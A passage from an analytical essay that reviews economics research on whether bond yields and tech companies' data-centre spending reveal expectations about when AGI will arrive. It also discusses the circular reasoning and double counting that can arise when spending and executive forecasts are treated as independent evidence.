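*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added models that anyone can download and modify, such as Meta's Llama, which Andrews and Farboodi had mostly left out. Across 47 models, bond yields fell by about 0.1 points around the release of closed models and rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was roughly zero. Metaculus forecasts of AGI moved similarly around both kinds of release. If yields followed investors' expected date for AGI, they should have moved the same way both times. Björkegren suggests that investors may care more about who will profit from AI, or how it will spread. He discloses an advisory role at a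 Microsoft institute, though it is hard to see which result Microsoft would have preferred.

These studies support the modest conclusion that bond investors haven't ignored AI. They don't provide an AGI date that an analyst could compare with an executive's forecast, because economists don't yet agree whether expecting AGI sooner should raise or lower yields.

### Company spending as a forecast

A company that spends billions of dollars on data centres risks more than an executive who gives an interview. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. The forecast for 2026 is about $755 billion, or 2.4% of American GDP, compared with roughly 1.5% at the peak of the telecommunications boom in the late 1990s. They estimate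 about $1.1 trillion for 2027, although none of the five companies has given formal guidance for that year.

Wachter and Wachter infer the companies' expectations from this spending. They assume that a company invests only as much as its expected profits justify, and calculate that the planned spending makes sense if AI has become about 2.7 times as productive. That gain alone would add about 5 percentage points to the economy's total growth by 2030. If similar jumps follow, the total could reach 58 points.

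The lower figure matters most for AGI timelines, because the companies could justify their spending without expecting AGI at all, as long as they expected many paying customers for somewhat better AI. The higher figures come from further jumps, to which Wachter and Wachter assign a 50% chance in each of two years. They were guided by the industry's own forecasts, so using the higher figures to check those forecasts would be circular. The paper discloses that one of the two economists also works for Point72, an investment firm.

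Their model gives another reason for caution about interest rates. In the model, long-run growth averages about 7% a year, yet the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point, because growth is so uncertain that people want safe assets. The simple formula, with σ at 1, would give a rise of about five points.

Sarma and colleagues point out that no earlier AI boom came close to this level of investment. The most ambitious project of the 1980s boom, a database of common-sense knowledge called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. But they add that the companies spending the most are often the ones making the boldest claims about AGI, so the spending doesn't independently confirm the claims. If an executive has talked himself into expecting AGI early, that belief will shape both his public forecasts and his company's spending.

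The companies' spending plans also depend on one another. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to use. If those two companies made the agreements because their leaders expect powerful AI soon, Amazon's spending partly reflects those leaders' forecasts. An analyst who treated Amodei's date and Amazon's spending as separate pieces of evidence would count some of his optimism twice.

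Companies that think AGI is unlikely can still spend heavily on it because they fear competitors. Suppose a company gives AGI a 10% chance within five years, but expects to lose $2 trillion in value if a rival builds it first. If spending $80 billion would halve the risk of that loss, it would save the company $100 billion on average, so the company should spend the money even though it is 90% sure that AGI won't arrive within five years. Sarma and colleagues add that these companies have enormous amounts of cash and few comparably attractive places to invest it.

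Spending changes that contradict a company's public claims would be more informative. If a company kept promising AGI within three years while cancelling data centres due to open in two, its investors would have good reason to doubt the promise, unless the company had found a way to use less computing power.
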